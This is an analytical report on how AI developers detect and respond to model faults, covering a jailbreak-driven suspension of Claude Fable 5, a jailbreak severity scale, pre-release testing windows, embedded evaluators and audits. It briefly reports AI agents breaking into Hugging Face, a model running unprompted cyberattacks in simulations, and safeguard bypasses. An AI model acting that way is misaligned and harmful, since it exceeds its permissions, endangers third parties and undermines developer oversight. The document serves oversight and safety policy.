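Suppose testers of the invented service show that a technique works in eight attempts out of ten. At that rate, it would succeed four times a day if users tried it five times, and 4,000 times a day if they tried it 5,000 times. The test proves that the fault exists in either case, but the daily harm depends on how many people know the technique, how many want to use it, and what they can do with the answers.

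The developer can search its records for the technique. Ten days at full exposure produce 500 million conversations. If a search would detect 80% of uses and finds none, there were probably fewer than four uses in those ten days, or about 0.4 a day. This estimate is much better than the testers could have given, and it is ready as soon as the search finishes. But it covers only past use, so once someone posts the technique on a popular forum, the developer has to repeat the search every few hours.

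### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers block requests that might help with hacking and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past these safeguards within days. The main events, in US Eastern time where a time is known, were:

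| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon, having told Anthropic of its finding, raises it with the US government |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a directive that places both models under export controls |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
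| Friday 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The report of the 1 p.m. deadline comes from a source at Anthropic, who told Axios that the officials gave no details of the threat.

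The directive prohibited access by any foreign national without a licence, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Fable 5 was suspended less than four days after its release, and access ended less than five hours after the directive. OpenAI's earlier rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. Restoring Fable 5 took 19 days.

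### The case for acting at once

The government has published few of its reasons. Anthropic said the directive gave no specifics. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

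Other officials gave reasons publicly or anonymously. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An official told Axios that the government did not treat other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar set by Mythos. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that some officials also objected to Anthropic releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up a planned clearinghouse for such models. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

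Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to the Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Semafor cited unnamed sources and could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion. If it was correct, the case for a quick suspension was much stronger than the public record suggests.

There is a reasonable argument for acting before anyone had confirmed how serious the finding was. Amazon's researchers had shown that one safeguard could fail. On 11 June, nobody could rule out that the same technique would unlock the abilities that had made Anthropic keep Mythos from the public, and an attacker who obtains a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) still has it after the developer fixes the safeguard. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the crisis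 would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the fault or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Some people who thought the finding was worthless still believed Anthropic should have complied. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi concludes that there was no jailbreak at all but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down, arguing that the White House must be able to demand a model's withdrawal for a good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

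Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It also said that it had seen the technique demonstrated only on a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

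Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different lengths of time. Under the rollback calculation given earlier, even a small probability of severe harm can justify a pause while someone checks. Checking whether weaker models can do the same thing takes hours or days. Anthropic had already made a first comparison with several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by the evening of the suspension. A pause of two or three days therefore seems defensible given what officials knew, but a 19-day pause needed better evidence than anyone has published.

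Anthropic might also have been able to make a narrower correction. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent Opus 4.8 a wider range of coding requests for a few days while it investigated. That would have inconvenienced programmers but kept Fable 5 available to everyone else.

The suspension also cut off some of the people who could have studied the fault. thezvi notes the concern that the controls shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test the safeguards. A directive with an exemption for approved testers would have let that work continue.

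### What outside experts concluded

Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the answer, so its word alone could not settle the dispute. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. In her assessment, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

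According to Moussouris, the researchers tested the models on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They then needed several manual steps to turn Fable 5's output into scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris considered this everyday defensive work for security teams. She also said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

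The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. She is therefore fairly independent, although Anthropic chose her and she campaigned against the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding vulnerabilities, but not uniquely so. The letter shows what experienced people thought of the policy, but it provides little evidence about the finding, since Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report.

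Anthropic later tested the finding more thoroughly and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the examples were easy enough for weak models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the published comparisons cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. thezvi proposes a better test, which uses real, unrepaired software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who does not know in advance where the flaw is would use the technique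 on Fable 5, to see whether they get further than people using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the agency's researchers agree that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's summary of their view.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* examines the process instead of the technical claim, and finds that the government had no public criteria for restricting a deployed model, such as a threshold separating a bug the developer can patch from a national emergency. It proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and present new evidence to renew any emergency order after 30 days.

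A written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to answer. But requiring ongoing harm would prevent the government from acting on most red-team findings, which are useful mainly because they can come before any harm occurs. A 30-day limit would not have shortened the suspension, which lasted 19 days. A one-week limit would work better for a finding that other experts can check within days.

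### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate offers less protection against persistent attackers than it seems. If attempts succeeded independently 1% of the time, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closed the account after five blocked attempts, the chance would be about 5%. The classifier therefore works best with monitoring that detects repeated attempts. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and a variation might succeed more often.

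The new classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted any repair would. Anthropic has not said how many more. Suppose the hypothetical service has 10 million programming conversations a day, and a similar repair wrongly blocks one more in every 200. An additional 50,000 conversations a day would then go to an older model. Most users would still get a useful answer, so each false alarm does little harm, but false alarms would recur every day until the developer improves the classifier.

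Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak confined to this margin unlocks only requests the company would allow if it could tell them apart from dangerous ones. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category.

A classifier may have a safety margin, meaning that it also blocks harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The margin makes dangerous requests less likely to succeed, but it probably makes red-team findings harder to interpret. With a wider margin, more of the possible bypasses give access only to harmless content. Each is still a real failure of the classifier, so the developer can't tell that it is unimportant by reproducing it and has to examine what content it gives access to.

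### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 12 June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way of describing how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

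| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
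| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or obvious |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then use judgement to raise this level, but not to lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a fault that will take a long time to repair, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that is worse than any of them alone.

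The floor stops a developer from calculating an inconvenient level and then explaining it away, but the developer can still choose low scores to begin with. An outside assessor should check the capability gain score first, because a zero there ends the process.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have high capability gain and high severity. If the same jailbreak led a present-day model to the same flaw, the level would be CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

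The severity of a finding can change over time. Capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve, while discoverability can jump within an hour if somebody posts the technique. A developer that takes three months to grade a finding should record how severe it was when it arrived, because the response had to match that severity.

Measuring against other available models can also understate risk. If several companies release equally capable models in the same month, a jailbreak of any one may appear to add nothing, even if together the models have made attacks much easier. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of each year, would reveal the combined increase.

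#### Scoring Amazon's finding

The author assigned the following scores based on the published descriptions. If Anthropic's later tests are right, the capability gain was zero and Amazon's finding was CJS-0.

The answer was less clear on 11 June. Breadth was above zero, because the technique had revealed several vulnerabilities. Ease of weaponisation was perhaps in the middle, since the researchers needed several manual steps. Discoverability could have been at either end of the scale. Amazon had reported the technique privately, which scores zero under the draft, but Moussouris found it easy, and an obvious technique gets the maximum score. The draft should specify which rule takes precedence. The higher score is the obvious choice, because keeping a technique private offers little protection if others can easily work it out.

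The two sides disagreed on capability gain, the score that mattered most. A scale would have directed both sides to the same question, though it would not have settled the disagreement. They could have tested that question on the first day by giving Amazon's examples to other models.

The scale also doesn't measure how often people use the jailbreak. A developer deciding whether to roll back a model also needs to search its usage records, because a jailbreak rated medium that thousands of people use could do more harm than one rated high that only its discoverer knows.

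### How fast a developer can respond

In its 2025 report, Anthropic described two kinds of response to jailbreaks. It could often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days. A more sophisticated attack might need new defences, which would take weeks to months. The choice depended on how widely known the jailbreak was, how well it worked, how much effort a repair would take and how the repair would affect legitimate users.

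Those times suited the report's main concern, which was a person without expert knowledge making a weapon. Anthropic expected that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a repair after ten days would usually interrupt the project. The report acknowledged that protection was weaker when a small amount of help was enough, as can happen in hacking. An attacker may need only one working exploit and can use it the same day, so a repair after ten days may come far too late.

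The repair of Fable 5 took at most 18 days, the time between the directive and the end of the controls. This is longer than the 10 days in the 2025 report, but it includes negotiations and government testing, so the classifier may have been ready earlier.

Since then, Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. None of these commitments specifies a time limit in hours. The promise of immediate action also applies only after confirmation, so it doesn't limit how long a report can wait or remain under investigation.

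Anthropic is creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock, which should shorten the time reports wait to be read. If staff read reports only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, a report that arrives at a random time waits 15 hours on average, and one sent on a Friday evening can wait 64. In the invented service, the new model at full exposure fails more than 300 times in 15 hours, which is triple the developer's limit. With someone always on duty, the wait might fall to minutes, and most of the response time would then be spent reproducing and grading the finding.

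## Third-party audits and outside evaluators

Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks in a public model, but outsiders need the developer's agreement to study its training records or unreleased versions, or to interview its staff. Negotiating that agreement takes time, as do arranging access, testing, reviewing the results, removing confidential material and publishing. Four kinds of outside examination spend their time differently and can affect different decisions:

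| Examination | Access it needs | Where most of the time goes | Decisions it can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | A nearly finished model, sometimes without its filters | Testing, which the launch date cuts short | The launch and its safeguards |
| Investigation after an incident | Logs of the incident and staff who can explain them | Arranging access, analysis and review | Repairs and the next release |
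| Evaluators inside the company | Versions from during training, training data, monitoring records and staff | Negotiation, then weeks or months of work | Further training, internal use, the next release and sometimes a rollback |
| Periodic audits required by law | A year's records of decisions, tests and incidents | Waiting for the next audit | The company's procedures and later models |

### Tests before release

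Developers usually give outside evaluators a model shortly before its launch. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published periods from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests. Most of the examples below involve METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, or the UK's AI Security Institute:

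| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
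| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The median testing time in miclchen's list is eight days. miclchen used an AI model for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the originals, so some entries may be wrong. The list also omits the many models for which nobody published a testing time. Some figures measure how long evaluators had access to a model, and others measure how long they worked on it, which can be shorter.

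Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only GPT-5's evaluation clearly comes close. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before launch and worked on it for three weeks.

Anthropic estimates that a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, which gives a rough idea of how likely testers are to miss one in a short window. If testers find these jailbreaks at random, once every 50 hours on average, one person working eight hours a day has a 38% chance of finding one in three days, 55% in a working week and 96% in 20 business days. Four people could put in the same 160 hours in one week, so a developer can partly make up for a short window by paying for a larger team.

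*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that automated tests are relatively quick but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do. Expert red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task take longer but provide better evidence of real risk. An evaluator with three days will probably have to rely on the quick tests.

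A short window can also produce no result. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, received versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. A developer should not count a missing assessment as a clean result, because it does not change the probability that the model has a fault.

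Whether to postpone a launch for a longer test depends largely on how much harm a missed fault would do. Suppose the developer of the invented service could extend one tester's work from one week to four. If the model has a fault, the extension raises the chance of finding it by 41 percentage points. If the model is sound, users go without it for another 21 days, a loss of 210 units at the earlier rate of 10 a day. If the developer would otherwise discover the fault after ten days at full exposure, the harm is 1,000 units, and the longer test is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 34%. If the developer is about to publish the weights and the harm would be 73,000 units, that threshold falls to 0.7%.

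Developers can avoid the delay by giving evaluators an earlier version while training continues. But the released model may then differ from the one the evaluators tested, as with GPT-4.5.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version is inadequate even when there is enough time for it. Some of the most severe risks, it argues, arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot check those procedures. Apollo offers embedded evaluation and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the Hugging Face break-in supports it. The break-in happened during a test well before any launch, so a final check would have come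 too late to prevent it.

### Private and published results

An evaluator's results can reach the developer before they reach the public. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had preliminary findings ten days after receiving the first version. Results like these can affect a launch even if the full report appears later.

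The gap is harder to establish for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began to roll it out on 3 September 2026, and the UK institute published its results on 28 September, 25 days later. The institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's classifiers against hacking switched off. ETV Bharat reports that Astra carried out cyberattacks unprompted in the institute's simulations at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates for one kind of attack of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

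The institute therefore probably had access before 3 September, but the public record does not show whether OpenAI had the results by then. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes their voluntary agreement as part of a close collaboration, so it is plausible that the institute shared the results privately by that date. In that case, OpenAI could have used them to decide who got access and with which safeguards; otherwise, they could affect only later steps of the rollout.

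Customers had to wait until 28 September either way. Until then, they had OpenAI's own comparison on internal coding tasks, in which Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be correct, because the tasks and safeguards were different. But a company deciding in mid-September whether to let Astra work on its network would have seen only OpenAI's reassuring finding.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so some results may never appear. Evaluators could make the two delays measurable by publishing four dates with every report: when they received access, when they first told the developer of a problem, when the developer responded, and when the report was finished.

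### Investigations after an incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and METR published an independent account about six weeks later, on 26 August. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to METR's opening summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July.

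The investigators spent six days on site, about a seventh of the 44 days between the end of the attack and publication. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them only two days, then invited them back twice. An agreement signed before any incident, naming the investigators and the records they may see, could shorten the wait. Redaction had little effect on what readers learned. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

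The investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' analyses often contained errors, missed important details or were overconfident. More days on site would probably have made the account more reliable, but would have delayed it.

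The account came out too late to help contain an attack that had ended in July. It was published eight days before the Astra rollout began, so it could still have informed the decision to release the model, although there is no public evidence that it did.

### Evaluators working inside the company

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have access like that of an employee, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, 65 days later, with agreements for four pilot projects:

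| Evaluator | Subject | Length and planned reports |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
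| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report, then a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's six-week project will start about 80 days after Altman's promise. If Apollo's four months began on the day of the announcement, they would end in mid-March 2027, six months after the promise. OpenAI must then have time to check the reports for confidential material.

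#### What the evaluators may see

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may use evidence including relevant code and data, reinforcement learning records with the models' reasoning and rewards, and checkpoints (versions saved during training) that it can query. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

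OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This removes one of the quicker ways for an outsider to learn of a problem, an informal word from a worried employee.

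METR may sample checkpoints, training and test records, and the results of OpenAI's monitoring for the selected run, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce can use "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A request that takes a week to settle would take up a sixth of the six-week pilot.

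#### What the evaluators may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions and limitations publicly an essential part of the agreement.

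Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so customers will not learn from its report if one has a serious fault, even though the fault could be directly relevant to the next launch. But the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce accepts no compensation from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused.

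#### The dispute over employee-level access

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

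thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regard the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. One recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised much more.

OpenAI responds that standards for embedded evaluation do not yet exist, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads that work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presents the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House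 Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The pilots may well satisfy that commitment, but Altman promised more than that in September.

The disagreement became public again in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*). Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

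The two descriptions are compatible because OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is also one part of one model's training. The run could contain a huge amount of evidence about one of Apollo's four claims, whether training rewards subversion. It would contain much less about another, whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because that depends on records from after training. Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

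Meinke complained less than three weeks after the announcement. Because Apollo had kept the right to discuss its conditions, outsiders learned of the possible gap while there was still time to widen access, rather than from a final report in 2027.

#### Anthropic's own pledge

Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, but OpenAI appeared to be the first to act, according to 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, which relays a TechCrunch report from 16 November. Anthropic had said it would set up such a programme but does not appear to have announced comparable agreements by early December, though it may be negotiating in private. Until it publishes its terms, outsiders cannot compare its evaluators' access with what OpenAI provides.

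### Audits required by law

An Illinois law will require annual audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. Annual audits are too infrequent to give timely warning of a new fault. If a fault begins at a random point in the year, the next audit is six months away on average. In those six months, the new model in the hypothetical service would fail about 91,000 times at full exposure, or about 900 times at 1% exposure.

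The developer may also have replaced the model by then. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company releases five models between annual audits, and a detailed examination of any one would mostly describe a product few people still use.

Procedures change more slowly than models, so it is useful for auditors to examine how the company handled the year's faults. They could compare the time of each alert with the time of the correction, and check whether staff had the authority the plan gave them. If auditors take a random sample of 60 alerts and find that staff handled all of them on time, they can be 95% confident that staff handled fewer than about 5% of the year's alerts late. An auditor with access to the logs could also check the alert times that OpenAI has published. These audits require the developer to keep records of its decisions for at least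 a year, much longer than the 30 days it may keep customers' conversations.

The choice of auditor also affects how soon audits can begin. In its comments on one developer's proposals for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that they rely on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. It suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. A government body could also examine several companies' records and notice a fault they share. But the suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can act on a finding without publishing its reasons, so government auditors would need publication rules too.

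### Whether an audit can come in time for a rollback

Audit reports usually come too late for a rollback decision. METR's took six weeks, and Apollo's will take at least four months. Tests before release are quick enough, but they can only inform the decision to launch.

An evaluator who can raise concerns during the work may warn the developer much sooner than one who waits for the final report. Suppose an embedded team finds the fault in the invented service on the tenth day after release, with the model at 1% exposure. If the team tells the developer that day, the model has failed about 50 times, and the developer has ten days to respond before failures reach its limit of 100. If the developer first learns of the fault from a report on day 150, the model has failed about 750 times. At full exposure, the model would reach the limit in 4.8 hours, so even the embedded team's warning would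 come more than nine days late.

Early warnings help only if somebody has to respond to them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Under Transluce's agreement, disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The published terms set no deadline for an answer at any stage. They describe a process for settling disputes about the assessment, which may not suit an urgent warning about a model in use.

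The current pilots also focus on training and internal use. A concern from METR about a training run could lead OpenAI to stop the run or postpone a launch. The concern would justify rolling back a public model only if that model came from the same run or had the same fault. Transluce will also test released models, so its concerns may be more relevant to rollback decisions.

A preliminary concern is more likely to be mistaken than a reviewed report, because the evaluator has had less time to rule out other explanations. A developer can allow for this by agreeing in advance to a mild first response, such as answering any serious concern within a day and not expanding the rollout until it has answered. A false alarm would then delay the rollout by a day at most, and a valid concern would reach the people deciding on a rollback months before the report.

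## Comparing the sources on speed and reliability

In one week, a developer may receive a spike in classifier flags, a few hundred complaints and a call from a worried embedded evaluator. To decide whether to roll back the model, the developer must compare these signals on a common scale and combine them into one probability that it is faulty.

### Five measures for every source

A developer can rate every source on its detection delay, sensitivity, false alarm rate, coverage (the kinds of fault it can report) and independence (how far it can report faults without the developer's cooperation). Detection delay needs both a typical and a worst-case figure, because an average of OpenAI's 15-minute and 54-day cases would describe neither case.

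Published figures for false alarms often give the share of alarms that are false, rather than the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. In the hypothetical service, the classifier's false alarm rate is 0.1%, but over 99% of its flags are false. A developer that mistakes the first figure for the second will trust the flags far too much.

Sensitivity is the hardest of the five to measure, because nobody has a list of the faults that every source missed. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard classification of incidents, so one company may record a fault as a serious incident while another treats the same fault as a routine bug.

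### Studies that compare sources

No published study appears to compare detection times across telemetry, complaints, incident reports, red-team findings and audits for frontier models. Researchers have made narrower comparisons in related areas.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. For the generative AI services, 11.0% of the monitors' alarms were false, compared with 6.6% of people's reports. People's reports may be false less often because an engineer or customer has usually looked at the problem before reporting it.

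Engineers resolved incidents faster when monitors detected them than when people reported them. Monitors' tickets often included diagnostic data, and 90.7% went to the right team at the first attempt. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents that people reported. Relying on complaints can therefore lengthen the response time as well as the detection delay. The study gives no delays in hours because company policy required the researchers to hide the actual numbers. Most of the severe incidents were failed deployments or poor service performance, and only 10.7% involved low-quality answers.

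*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared company reports of self-driving car collisions with entries for the same kind of harm in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while companies reported between 0 and 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late reports raised the correlation only to 0.20, so lateness does not explain the mismatch.

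Reports of self-driving incidents came a mean of 170 days after the event, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot. If the delays for self-driving cars follow a log-normal distribution, as the study's fitted parameters suggest, their median is about 17 days. Even by median delay, the same database can be much slower for one kind of harm than for another.

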